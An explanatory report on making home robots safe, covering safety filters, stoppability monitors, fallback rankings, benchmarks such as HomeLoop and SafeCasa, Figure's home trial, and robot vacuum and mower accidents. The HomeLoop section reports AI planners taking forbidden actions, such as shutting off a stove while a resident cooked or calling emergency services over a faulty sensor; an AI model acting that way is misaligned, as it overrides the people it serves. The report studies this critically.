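The semantic filters that keep a cup of water away from a laptop rely on control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe region, where h is zero. For a robot that needs room to brake, h can be the distance D to the nearest person minus the stopping distance:

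h = D − (v·t + v²/(2a))

With a full cup at 0.8 metres per second and a person 1.5 metres away, h is 1.5 − 1.04 = 0.46 metres. As h approaches zero, the filter slows the robot, overriding the task software if necessary. The calculation is fast enough to repeat continuously, but it is reliable only if the designer has found a suitable h, the robot has located the person correctly and the braking rate is right. If the floor is wet and the wheels can brake at only 0.2 m/s², the robot needs 1.84 metres to stop, 80 centimetres more than the filter allows for.

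Reachability analysis works backwards from a collision to find every state from which the robot can no longer avoid it, even with its best response. For example, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second towards a child sitting 0.5 metres ahead is already too close to brake in time. The analysis can also allow for the worst disturbance within stated bounds, such as a child crawling towards the robot at half a metre per second. The result holds only if those bounds and the model of the robot are correct, so a child who gets up and runs may invalidate it.

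Exact reachability also needs too much computation for a complicated robot. The Unitree G1, a humanoid that many laboratories use, has 29 joints. If a program recorded only ten possible angles and ten possible speeds for each joint, it would have to consider 10⁵⁸ combinations.

A third approach is to keep a simple, trusted backup controller, such as one that brakes at 0.4 m/s² and holds the mug level. Before each action, a monitor predicts whether the backup could still stop the robot safely afterwards. Suppose a child is sitting 1.2 metres ahead and the task software would keep the robot moving at 0.8 m/s for another quarter of a second. That would leave 1 metre, less than the 1.04 metres the backup needs, so the monitor switches to the backup immediately. A predictive safety filter works similarly, but keeps updating a complete backup path as the robot moves.

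This design suits vision-language-action models because the monitor doesn't need information about how the model chose its action. The design assumes that the prediction is accurate and that the backup works with the robot's current load and in its current room. Tsai and colleagues also assume that the task software can't bypass the safety mechanism, a condition all of these methods must meet to protect anyone.

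### Learning when a humanoid can still stop

Researchers estimate a humanoid's safe states from simulated stops because nobody can compute them exactly. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave a Unitree G1 a fallback that brings it to a standing position with both feet on the floor and its arms in a set posture. They simulated this fallback from many moments of a task where the robot picks up, carries and puts down an object. They then trained a neural network to predict whether a stop would succeed, so that the robot could start the fallback while it could still stop successfully.

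In most of the unsafe stops, the robot kept its legs still and hit something with its upper body while moving into its standard posture, rather than falling. A fallback that is safe in an empty room can therefore knock a vase off a shelf. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object.

In five runs on the physical robot, the monitor caught 94.1% of unsafe states, but it would also have interrupted the robot in 30% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that a more cautious threshold can meet SIL 2, an industrial grade of reliability, by catching more than 99% of unsafe states, but that figure comes from simulation, where the same threshold also flagged 38% of safe states. On simulated floors with more grip than usual, the monitor caught 74.7% of unsafe states instead of 88.8%, because the robot tripped over its own feet as it braked. A thick carpet might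 have the same effect.

Sometimes a robot can no longer stop upright, and trying to do so makes the fall worse. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that chooses between stopping and falling in a controlled way. One network estimates how likely a stop is to succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unavoidable fall. The robot tries to stop only if both estimates have been favourable over several recent readings. Otherwise its joints switch to a damping mode, which resists movement as the robot falls.

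The researchers started 179,650 simulated stops from the poses and speeds of recorded human movements, and 96.4% succeeded. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and a robot in a living room should move more slowly than that. The networks wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures cover all the simulated runs, the networks must also have rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. That caution may suit a robot in an empty hall, but at home an unnecessary fall could injure someone. The networks also receive no camera images, so they can't account for a toddler sitting where the robot would land.

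### Keeping a safe response available

Tsai and colleagues call the general requirement "protection viability". A robot's protection is viable as long as the robot still has a safe response it can carry out in time. This can stop being true well before any harm occurs.

In one of their thought experiments, a person steps in front of a robot that is carrying an empty cup on one trip and a full one on the next. With the stopping distances above, the robot with the empty cup needs 56 centimetres, so it can stop before reaching a person who appears 80 centimetres ahead. With the full cup, it needs 1.04 metres to stop gently, so it must either hit the person or brake hard and risk a spill. Tsai and colleagues would have it avoid the person first and then limit the spill. But the main mistake came earlier, when the robot approached too fast to stop gently in time with a full cup.

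The robot can preserve its options by slowing down before it needs to. If it can see only 60 centimetres beyond a doorway, it should carry a full cup through at no more than about 0.56 metres per second, and even this limit assumes that anyone behind the door stays still.

Like speed, a load or a cluttered room can rule out a safe response. A robot with a tray in both hands can't steady a falling jug, and one in a cluttered room may have nowhere to put a mug. Before it picks up the mug, it should therefore check that there is somewhere along the route to set it down. This check takes almost no time, whereas finding a free surface in an emergency may be impossible.

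Tsai and colleagues note that fast software that reacts without waiting for the planner needs enough context beforehand. As soon as the robot lifts the mug of tea, the planner could signal to the safety layer that the load is hot and full, that the top speed is 0.56 metres per second and that any stop must be gentle unless a person is in the way. The safety layer can then enforce those limits without having to identify the load itself.

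### Leaving a task unfinished

Tsai and colleagues extend safe noncompletion from the load in the robot's hand to any process the robot has started, because cancelling a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. For example, a robot that abandons cooking should turn off the hob first.

A useful test of a fallback is whether the room would stay safe if the robot's battery ran out an hour later. Holding a mug over the sofa fails this test, as does leaving it on a low table within a baby's reach, but putting it at the back of the kitchen counter passes. The robot should also tell someone what it left undone and where it put things, since a person who expects the hob to be off may not check it.

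Tsai and colleagues want evaluations to distinguish safe noncompletion from both unsafe failure and unnecessary refusal, because a robot that refuses every difficult task doesn't deserve the same credit as one that stops when continuing would be unsafe.

### Ranked fallbacks for three tasks

A designer can rank the fallbacks for each task in advance, and the robot can use the highest-ranked one that is still possible. The example rankings below put people and animals before property, and place actions higher if they leave the load somewhere stable.

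| Rank | A wheeled robot carries hot tea and a baby crawls towards it | An arm moves a lamp and feels its cord go tight around a pitcher | A humanoid carries a laundry basket and a dog runs at its legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop gently, then put the mug on a surface the baby can't reach | Move the lamp back the way it came until the cord is slack, then set it down | Stand still with both feet on the floor, then lower the basket once the dog has moved away |
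| 2 | If no surface is free, back away slowly, hold the mug high and level, and call an adult | If the way back is blocked, set the lamp down where the cord is loosest and ask for help | If it is losing its balance, step away from the dog and any people |
| 3 | If a gentle stop would be too late, brake hard and keep the mug on the side away from the baby | If it can't set the lamp down, hold it still and call someone | If it can't stay upright, fall in a controlled way towards clear floor |
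| Avoid | Cutting power to the gripper | Letting go of the lamp in mid-air | Cutting power while it is standing |

Freezing isn't always a good default. In the lamp example, if the robot stops dead, the cord keeps pulling on the pitcher, so it is safer for the robot to move back slightly.

The order also depends on the load. If the mug contains cold water, the robot can brake hard as soon as it detects the baby, because a wet floor matters much less than a collision. If the contents are unknown, the robot should drive as if the drink were hot.

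## Testing in simulation and in homes the robot has never seen

A robot with a ranked list of fallbacks still has to be tested to see whether it follows the list, and videos are poor evidence that it does. In Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy*, a humanoid sprays and wipes a dirty surface, tosses a pillow onto the couch and turns off the television with the remote. The robot can evidently do these things, but Figure doesn't give the number of attempts, so a viewer can't tell how often it succeeds. The video also doesn't show what the robot would do if a toddler were sitting where the pillow lands.

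To judge whether a robot is ready for a home, testers need to know how often it finishes a job, how often it does so without harming anything, whether its behaviour changes when the danger changes, and whether the results hold in a home it has never entered. No published test seems to measure all four.

### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test checks whether a robot responds to a danger or just happens to behave safely. Testers keep the request, the room and the objects the same, change one fact that matters for safety, and compare what the robot does.

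Suppose they ask a robot to bring hot tea to the sofa. In 20 runs they put a realistic doll of a crawling baby on the rug, and in 20 others they put a cushion of the same size in the same spot. They repeat the runs because many policies choose their movements partly at random. A simple score is:

D = P(protective action | danger) − P(protective action | no danger)

If the robot puts the tea out of reach in 18 of the doll runs and 3 of the cushion runs, D is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A robot that refuses to carry tea scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always drives on scores 0 − 0 = 0. If the testers had used only the doll, the robot that refuses to carry tea would have scored a perfect 1.

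Testers should also change details that don't matter, such as the colour of the rug. If the robot's behaviour changes too, it has probably learned the wrong cue.

Sometimes the robot can't see the fact that matters. For example, two folded cloths may look identical although one still has paint inside. The robot should check both cloths, then treat them differently based on what it finds. If it wipes the chair without checking, it fails the test even when the cloth is clean.

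Paired tests, like risk assessment, are limited by what people think of, because somebody has to choose which fact to change. A tester who has never considered tangled cords won't test how the robot handles a lamp when its cord is loose and then when the cord is caught around a pitcher.

### One smoke alarm, four causes

*HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds groups of tests like this around household alarms. Its simulated robot has two arms on a wheeled base and can use the house's networked cameras, sensors and appliances. When the smoke alarm goes off, a pan may be about to catch fire or already burning, a resident may be cooking, or the sensor may be faulty. The alert is the same in all four cases. The robot must turn off the stove and call emergency services if there is a fire, but do neither if someone is cooking. Leak, fall and doorbell alerts also have both serious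 and harmless causes.

The researchers used six AI models as the robot's planner and ran each one twice on 20 tasks. A run passed only if it met every requirement. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 12 tasks each time and scoring 61.9% when the five kinds of task were weighted equally. Across all the models, 122 of 240 runs failed. The model took a forbidden action in 42 of the failed runs and missed a required intervention in 16. The most common fault, in 59 runs, was leaving an object or part of the house in the wrong state.

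The table shows how often each model turned off the stove or the water after a smoke or leak alarm.

| Model | Real hazard (6 runs) | Harmless cause or faulty sensor (8 runs) | Median time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 8 | 0.5 s |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.7 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 5 | 22.7 s |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 1 | 16.9 s |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 8 | 0.6 s |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 6 | 24.8 s |

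Astra and Luna turned something off every time, so their D for this action is zero. Astra had the highest overall score, but its first response didn't depend on whether there was a hazard. In the cooking task, it turned off the stove before looking through any camera and identified the resident about 15 seconds later.

Gemma had the largest D, at 4/6 − 1/8 = 0.54, and took no forbidden action in its 40 runs. But it often did too little. Including further experiments in the same house, it placed an emergency call in only one of the 20 runs that required one, and it never stopped the real leak. The overall ratio of wrongful to missed interventions, more than two to one, therefore combines models with opposite faults. The ratio is 42 to 8 without Gemma and 0 to 8 for Gemma alone.

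Astra's haste is partly defensible. Turning off a stove delays dinner, whereas a pan fire can destroy the house, so a robot might reasonably act first. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats an unnecessary intervention and a missed emergency as equal failures, despite their different consequences. But in the heating-pan task, the pan didn't ignite until 170 seconds after the alarm, and the models that looked first typically acted within 25 seconds, so looking first would have added little risk. Astra's call to emergency services when the smoke sensor was merely faulty is also harder to excuse.

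Those times exclude the models' computing time, because the simulation pauses while a model prepares its answer. Qwen typically needed another 89 seconds of real time before it acted. When the researchers added the recorded delays to a replay, one result changed. Qwen shut off a leak too late to stay within the 60-litre limit.

Pauses can matter much more when a hazard spreads quickly. ElMallah and colleagues describe an older test with simulated fires and floods, in which GPT-4 was the best agent when the simulation waited for it. When other researchers let the hazards keep spreading, GPT-4 did worse on average than a set of fixed rules. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore recommends testing robots while their surroundings change.

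### The same model in ten more homes

A robot can also pass a test because the house happens to suit it. ElMallah and colleagues therefore tried Gemma in ten more simulated homes based on real apartment plans. They used 174 combinations of home and task. A scripted program with full information had completed all of them, so every task was possible.

Gemma passed 73 of them, or 42.0%. If it had repeated its results from the main house, it would have passed 105, or 60.3%. Compared with the main house, it lost 40 successes and gained 8. Its success rate on hazard tasks fell from 70.6% to 47.1%.

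Gemma's restraint largely disappeared too. It took forbidden actions in 15 runs, and turned off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes tested. A company that relied on the original 40 runs would have concluded that Gemma doesn't interfere with people who are cooking. The comparison covers one model and one run per combination, so chance may explain some of the loss of restraint, but it can hardly explain the stove result in seven homes out of eight.

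When the researchers removed the camera images but kept labels for objects and people's postures, Astra passed nine tasks instead of 12. In one run it called emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed. In another experiment, the researchers showed the models the cost of each action. The costs were meant to discourage waste, but they also discouraged Astra from doing a chore. It left the laundry in the dryer and messaged the resident, which it described as "the best inexpensive option".

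HomeLoop mainly tests judgement. Its robot follows planned paths without keeping its balance or controlling its motors, and it gets object labels from the simulator's data, so a model could pass every task and still spill the tea when controlling a physical robot.

### Staged accidents and real ones

SafeCasa, by Kim and colleagues, concentrates on movement, but it tests whether an AI model can recognise an unsafe run, not whether a robot changes its behaviour when a danger appears. To get recordings of accidents, the researchers edited safe demonstrations by making the gripper open early, weakening its grasp or putting an obstacle in the arm's path. People also recorded runs that steered around the added obstacles, so the collection contains both collisions and avoidance.

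For a more realistic check, the researchers ran Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 on six simulated pick-and-place tasks, for 600 runs in total. Two people watched the videos and labelled the unsafe runs. The researchers set aside 80 runs with unclear or unusual labels, which left 520.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 358 | 41 | 10% |
| Task failed | 79 | 42 | 35% |

One in ten completed tasks was unsafe. The true share could be higher, because some of the excluded runs contained more than one unsafe event. Fan and colleagues found a share several times higher in a simulated kitchen, but they used strict limits and so counted small nudges that a person watching a video might miss or ignore. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as unsafe.

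The staged accidents differed from the ones the policy caused. Early releases made up 171 of the 452 unsafe training examples, or 38%, but only 5 of the policy's 83 unsafe runs, or 6%. One trained judge was right about 81% of staged and human-controlled runs but only 72% of the policy's own. Even the 72% may be optimistic, because the researchers chose video frames around the known moment of each accident, which a monitor in a home would have to detect.

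Testers who rely on staged accidents need to compare them with what the robot does when nobody interferes. The scenes in SafeCasa contain no people or animals, so a dropped bowl can't hit anyone.

### Figure's test in 30 rented homes

In September 2026, Figure published results from the largest counted test of a humanoid in unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), said the company had rented the 30 homes used in the test, all in the San Francisco Bay Area.

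A post on a Korean programmers' forum, 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), copies the counts from Figure's chart.

| Task | What counted as success | Completed | Without the human dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
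| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The last number is 8% in the chart but 9% in Figure's text. Both versions of the model had the same design and the same training for each chore, so the human dataset very probably explains most of the improvement.

Figure gave the robot no credit for a partly finished task. If a person had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure. The training data for the chores did not include the toys, towels and bedding, and Figure did not collect data in the homes or adjust the model to them. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

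Scores are much lower when the robot has to complete the whole task. If it handled each of 14 toys independently with the same chance of success, a 40% success rate on the whole task would mean about 94% per toy, since 0.94^14 is roughly 0.4. Although 94% is respectable for one toy, it is too low for a living room, where somebody can trip over a single missed toy.

The test covered new homes and new objects but not new chores. Figure had already trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere and used a separate version of the model for each, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. In the company's video, Figure's staff scatter the objects and hand the robot the basket, as 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports. Some people in the industry argue that the model doesn't generalise at all, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*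 (2026). That seems too harsh given 237 successes in homes the robot had never entered, but the test didn't show how the robot would handle a request it hasn't trained for.

The 56% result also gives little information about safety. The published totals combine safety interventions with missed toys and badly folded towels, so nobody outside Figure can tell whether people stepped in twice or 100 times among the 183 failures. A successful attempt needed no safety intervention, but the robot might still have scratched a table during it. Separate counts of interventions, damage and unfinished tasks would be far more useful to a family than one overall percentage.

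### Reliability by chore

Rivière and Denain (2026) wrote *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of the evidence, for the research group Epoch AI in February, seven months before Figure's test. They rated each chore by how close robots were to doing it outside a laboratory.

| Chore | Best evidence | Tested in new homes? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding simple laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Yes | Validated in the lab |
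| Tidying a bedroom | One system did every part, though often not at the first try | Yes | Validated in the lab |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Robots had shown parts of the job but never all of it | Partly | Significant limits in the lab |
| Taking out the rubbish | Robots had shown parts; one company used remote control for many unusual cases | No | Significant limits in the lab |
| Watering plants | Robots poured water, but spilled it or wet the leaves | No | Significant limits in the lab |
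| Cooking simple meals | Robots had shown separate skills, such as grilling meat | No | Early research |

Most of the evidence from new homes came from Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes the biggest challenge in robotics as generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting. The company trained the π0.5 model on data from about 104 homes. In unfamiliar homes, it did almost as well as a model trained in those homes. A later model folded 50 new items in a new home.

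A robot's success rate depends as much on the conditions as on the chore. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. A family's laundry varies more than napkins, which are nearly identical. The review suggests that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with over 90% reliability could find a large market at about $20,000. Figure's best result in unfamiliar homes was 67%, so its robot isn't ready by that measure, which doesn't include safety.

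The ratings describe whether robots can do a job, not whether they do it without causing harm. A robot that breaks one glass in every hundred dishwasher loads might look reliable in such a table.

### Weeks in occupied homes

A robot that works for 15 minutes in a rented house doesn't have to cope with a flat battery, a lost network connection or a resident who has misunderstood it. Field trials in the 2010s were much longer. The EU-funded Hobbit project placed a wheeled robot with an arm in the homes of 18 people aged 75 or over in Austria, Greece and Sweden, for a total of 371 days. The researchers concluded that some problems, such as people misinterpreting what the robot was doing, appeared only in users' own homes. The STRANDS project ran mobile robots for 104 days and 116 kilometres across four deployments in security and care settings. These robots did far simpler work than Figure's,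 so we can't use their records to judge how safe a modern humanoid would be.

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring false alarms per day, recovery time after faults, and long-term reliability. Recovery time matters especially in private homes, which usually have nobody on site to repair a robot. A robot that stops in a hallway twice a week and recovers in ten seconds is a nuisance, but one that blocks the hallway for three hours could trap someone who uses a wheelchair.

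Newer home trials have not yet produced such figures. GigaAI has planned a trial of its SeeLight S1 in 100 households in Wuhan, but by early December it did not appear to have published any results or confirmed that the full trial had begun. Tau Robotics' cleaning service in San Francisco works in customers' homes, but a remote operator was still controlling the robot, so a clean kitchen there is weak evidence of what the robot can do alone.

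### Who the tests leave out

Most of these tests omit the people and animals that make homes difficult.

| Test | Adults | Children | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCasa | None | None | None |
| HomeLoop | Simulated residents, couriers and intruders | None in the 20 tasks | None in the 20 tasks |
| Figure's 30 homes | Staff | Not reported | Not reported |

HomeLoop is the only one of the three that tests how a robot treats visitors, and two extra tasks test whether the robot can find the right person when three people share the house. ASIMOV includes questions about injuries to people, but a model can answer them without moving a robot arm, and FailBench's published test dropped objects only onto other objects. These gaps are serious because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list pets, visitors and mobility aids among the things that make private homes unpredictable.

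Testers should not let an untested robot carry hot tea past a real baby. They can instead use crawling dolls, remote-controlled toy animals and a mug of cold water. Adult volunteers can play confused visitors, with someone ready to stop the robot. Even a thorough staged test leaves some behaviour untried, because a doll won't grab the robot's arm out of curiosity as a baby might.

### What a trial without injuries proves

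Suppose a company tries its robot in 30 homes and nobody is hurt. If the chance of an injury during the trial is p in each home, the chance of no injuries at all is (1 − p)³⁰. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with this result, statisticians usually look for the p that makes it only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 30 homes, it gives 3/30, or 10%, and the exact answer is 9.5%. A robot that would injure somebody in nearly one home in ten could therefore complete the trial without injuring anyone. With 100 homes, as in the Wuhan plan, the limit would fall to about 3%.

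The same reasoning applies to hours of use. If injuries happen independently at a steady rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ. To show that a robot injures people less than once per 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without an injury. One injury during the trial raises that to about 47,000 hours.

Figure's test was far shorter. 박정환 lists time limits of three minutes per towel and one minute per toy, pillow and side of the duvet. Even if all 420 attempts had run to those limits, the robots would have worked for about 72 hours. If nobody was hurt, the test rules out only injury rates above roughly one per 24 hours. Hobbit's 371 days amount to about 8,900 hours, but the robot wasn't moving for most of them.

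One injury per 10,000 hours would also be a poor standard for a popular product. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, that standard would allow two injuries every day. Showing a rate below one per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without an injury, which no company could collect before its first sale.

The test hours also have to resemble the use the company wants to permit. If only ten of the 30 homes had a dog, the limit for homes with dogs would be about 26%. If none had a baby, the trial would set no limit for homes with babies. A software update can invalidate earlier hours, because the new version may move differently.

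Companies can learn faster by counting events that are more common than injuries, such as spills, unplanned contacts and safety interventions. If a robot makes 60 unplanned contacts in 1,000 hours, the true rate is probably between 45 and 80 per 1,000 hours. That rate doesn't measure how many contacts would injure someone, which depends on whether the robot bumps a table leg or a small child. But if the count doubles after an update, the company has a good reason to withdraw the update before anyone is hurt.

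If 1X delivers the 10,000 NEOs that customers have reserved and each works an hour a day, the robots will accumulate the missing 30,000 hours in three days. Those hours will be evidence of safety only if somebody reliably records any injuries.

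## What robot vacuums and mowers have shown in use

Millions of homes have a robot vacuum or mower, so these machines have a much longer record around pets and children than any humanoid robot. The record is patchy because nobody counts most of their mistakes, but it includes enough accidents and experiments to compare vacuums, whose errors are usually harmless, with mowers, which carry blades.

### Why most vacuum errors are harmless

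A basic robot vacuum recognises almost nothing. Its front bumper is a loose shell that presses a switch when it hits something, and the robot then backs up and turns. Cliff sensors under the front edge shine infrared light at the floor. If too little light reflects back, the robot treats the spot as the top of a staircase. The wheels hang on springs, so if somebody lifts the robot or it drives over an edge, a wheel drops and a switch stops the motors.

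A robot vacuum's infrared cliff sensors can mistake a black rug for a drop because the rug reflects so little light. The robot then won't cross the rug, but the only consequence is that it doesn't get cleaned.

Low mass and speed keep most of the remaining errors from doing harm. A 3.5-kilogram vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 21 joules for an average humanoid walking at 0.8 metres per second. With the same contact stiffness as in the earlier collision example, the vacuum's peak force is 0.3 × √(3.5 × 10,000) ≈ 56 newtons. That is less than the 65 newtons of force with which the old industrial specification allowed a robot to press against an adult's face.

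### Pet waste, cords and socks

A bumper only detects objects firm enough to press it in. Dog mess is too soft and too low to do this, so a basic vacuum drives through it. The objective of covering the whole floor then makes the mistake much worse, because the robot carries the mess into every room. At 0.3 metres per second, it travels 540 metres in half an hour.

A robot vacuum's brush winds in cords and socks until its motor stalls, and the owner has to cut the robot free. A weak motor limits the damage, but the robot may still pull down whatever is attached to the cord.

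In 2021 iRobot, which makes the Roomba, launched the j7+, a vacuum with a front camera. The company had trained its software to identify and avoid pet waste, according to iPhone in Canada's *iRobot Launches AI-Powered Roomba j7+ Vacuum That Can Avoid Your Pet’s Poop*. Such training needs labelled pictures of real floors, which is why test vacuums were recording the images that later leaked.

iRobot backed the feature with a guarantee. Its chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, said other companies made similar claims but iRobot was the first to risk money on them, as Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* reports. Under the Australian terms in iRobot's *Pet Owner Official Promise*, the company replaces a new robot free of charge if it fails to avoid solid cat or dog waste within a year of purchase. The promise excludes every other material, so an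 owner whose robot drives through cat vomit gets nothing. It also offers a new robot, not a new carpet.

The guarantee shows that iRobot expected few claims, but it doesn't show how well the camera works. Suppose only one robot in 20 encounters pet waste, ten times a year, and misses it 1% of the time. Each of those robots has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% chance of at least one accident, so iRobot would replace only about one robot in 200. If the miss rate were 5%, iRobot would replace about one in 50, which might still be affordable.

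Reports disagree about whether the j7+ could avoid socks at launch. Tom's Guide's *The new Roomba j7+ is the first robot vac* lists cables and socks as well as pet waste, while iPhone in Canada reports that it would not avoid shoes and socks at first. iRobot now extends its promise to ten models, including several in its 505 and 705 series. It doesn't appear to publish how often any of them fails to avoid an object, so buyers can't compare the models on this.

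The j7+ photographs doubtful obstacles and sends the pictures to an app, where the owner can tell it to clean around an object or create a zone it must keep out of. The robot drives on without waiting for a reply, so the owner can answer hours later. However, Consumer Reports notes that the robot takes these pictures only after it has mapped the home and completed a cleaning session, so the owner can't give this guidance during the first run, when the most things are unfamiliar.

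### A woman asleep on the floor

On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was sleeping on her floor when a robot vacuum sucked in her hair. She woke in pain, couldn't free herself and called the fire department. Two paramedics removed her hair from the nozzle, and she lost several strands but escaped serious injury, according to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015). Some articles called the machine a Roomba, but iRobot said it was not one of its models, according to an update to Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015).

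None of the basic sensors would have helped, because hair doesn't press a bumper and the robot's wheels stayed on the floor. The suction and brush worked as designed, pulling in thin fibres lying on the ground. The robot ran for about a minute before it stopped.

The accident involved a person in a place where the designers may not have expected one, rather than a strange object. But sitting and sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a company selling vacuums there could reasonably have foreseen it. A brush that stops and reverses as soon as it meets unusual resistance would reduce the injury, as it would if the brush caught a long scarf or a toddler's hair.

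### What a blade changes

A robot vacuum can safely locate objects by bumping into them. A robot mower uses much the same method, with sensors that detect a collision, a lift or a tilt, but it has blades spinning under its body. If an animal is low enough to fit under the front edge, the mower may cut it before any sensor reacts.

Hedgehogs are particularly exposed because they feed on lawns at night, when many owners run their quiet mowers. Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, tested 18 mower models on hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They drove each model at four animals, from juveniles under 200 grams to adults of about a kilogram. They tested each animal lying with its back to the mower, lying with its belly to it and standing facing it, which made 216 tests.

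In every test on a hedgehog over 200 grams, the mower had to touch the animal to detect it. These tests included models with ultrasonic sensors and one with a camera. No mower detected the smallest juveniles. In 36 of the 54 tests on them, the mower drove over the animal without visibly injuring it, because its body was lower than the blades.

Results in the other 180 tests varied widely between mower models. The researchers recorded separately whether a mower ran over the animal and whether it broke the skin.

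| Mower | Blades | Ran over the animal | Broke the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardena Sileno Life | Pivoting | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Husqvarna Automower 450X | Pivoting | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Robomow RS635 Pro (camera) | Fixed | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stiga Autoclip 530 SG | Fixed | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Stihl iMow 422PC | Fixed | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 3000 | Pivoting | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

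Injuries ranged from small punctures to severed legs and, in one case, a partial decapitation. Fixed blades broke the skin in 27 of 50 tests (54%). Pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, broke the skin in 18 of 130 (14%). Mowers with a skid plate, a guard beneath the blades, injured the animal in 1 of 38 tests.

These differences are large, but the study can't fully establish their causes. Its analysis treated every test as independent, although each mower was tested about ten times. The Honda Miimo HRM 3000 alone caused 8 of the 18 injuries from pivoting blades. All four models with skid plates came from Husqvarna, so the effect attributed to the plate may come from something else in that company's designs.

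### A second experiment and a proposed safety test

In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with 19 models, six positions and animals weighing 250 to 600 grams. Most of the tests took place at Husqvarna's headquarters, and only Husqvarna and Stihl had agreed to supply mowers. One mower turned away before touching the hedgehog but drove over it when the researchers repeated the run. They suspect the mower had detected their camera on the first run.

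This time the analysis allowed for differences between mowers and found no clear effect of blade type, skid plates or any other feature. That is only weak evidence that pivoting blades don't reduce harm, because just two of the 19 models had fixed ones. Newer models were generally less harmful, so makers seem to have improved something that the experiment couldn't identify.

The animal's position made little difference, although hedgehogs standing at an angle to the mower may have been injured slightly more often. Height mattered more, with the risk of injury rising until the animal was about 7 centimetres tall, then falling. This is probably because very low animals fit under the blades and tall ones push against the front of the mower, while those in between slip under the edge and reach the blades.

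Tests with dead animals can't show whether a live one would run away or curl up. In *Facing Danger*, a study of live hedgehogs and a disarmed mower, the animals tended either to run away or to stand still, often with the snout tucked in. So some hedgehogs flee, contrary to the common claim that they never do, but many stay in the mower's path.

From these results, Rasmussen and colleagues designed a safety test for new mowers that uses two crash-test dummies instead of carcasses. One dummy is 7 centimetres tall and the other at least 10. The mower drives at each dummy 60 times, 20 in each of three standing positions. It fails if it would have injured a hedgehog even once. To earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label, it must also never run over a dummy. In 2023 the researchers were still developing the dummies, and they wanted makers to be able to 3D-print them from a free design.

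By the rule of three, even if a mower caused no injuries in 60 runs, the true risk for a hedgehog of that size could still be as high as 5% per collision. The test is demanding by the standards of home robotics, but it has no dummy for the smallest juveniles, which no mower detected in 2021.

### Injured hedgehogs in German gardens

Collision tests can't show how often mowers meet hedgehogs, so Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, collected reports from 71 carers through a Facebook group. Over 16 months, the carers reported 370 hedgehogs with cuts, of which at least 175 (47%) died or had to be put down. About 60% had wounds more than 12 hours old when found.

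Nobody established which tool made each cut. SmartHome Kompass' *47 % der verletzten Igel sterben* attributes the injuries of all 370 hedgehogs to robot mowers, but string trimmers and other tools cause similar wounds. Berger compared the number of fresh cuts across days of the week. German noise rules forbid most garden machines on Sundays but allow robot mowers, so if other tools caused most of the injuries, there should be fewer fresh cuts on Sundays. Berger found no such drop, which suggests that robot mowers caused many of the injuries. But the differences between days were small enough to be chance, so this is weak evidence and doesn't establish how many.

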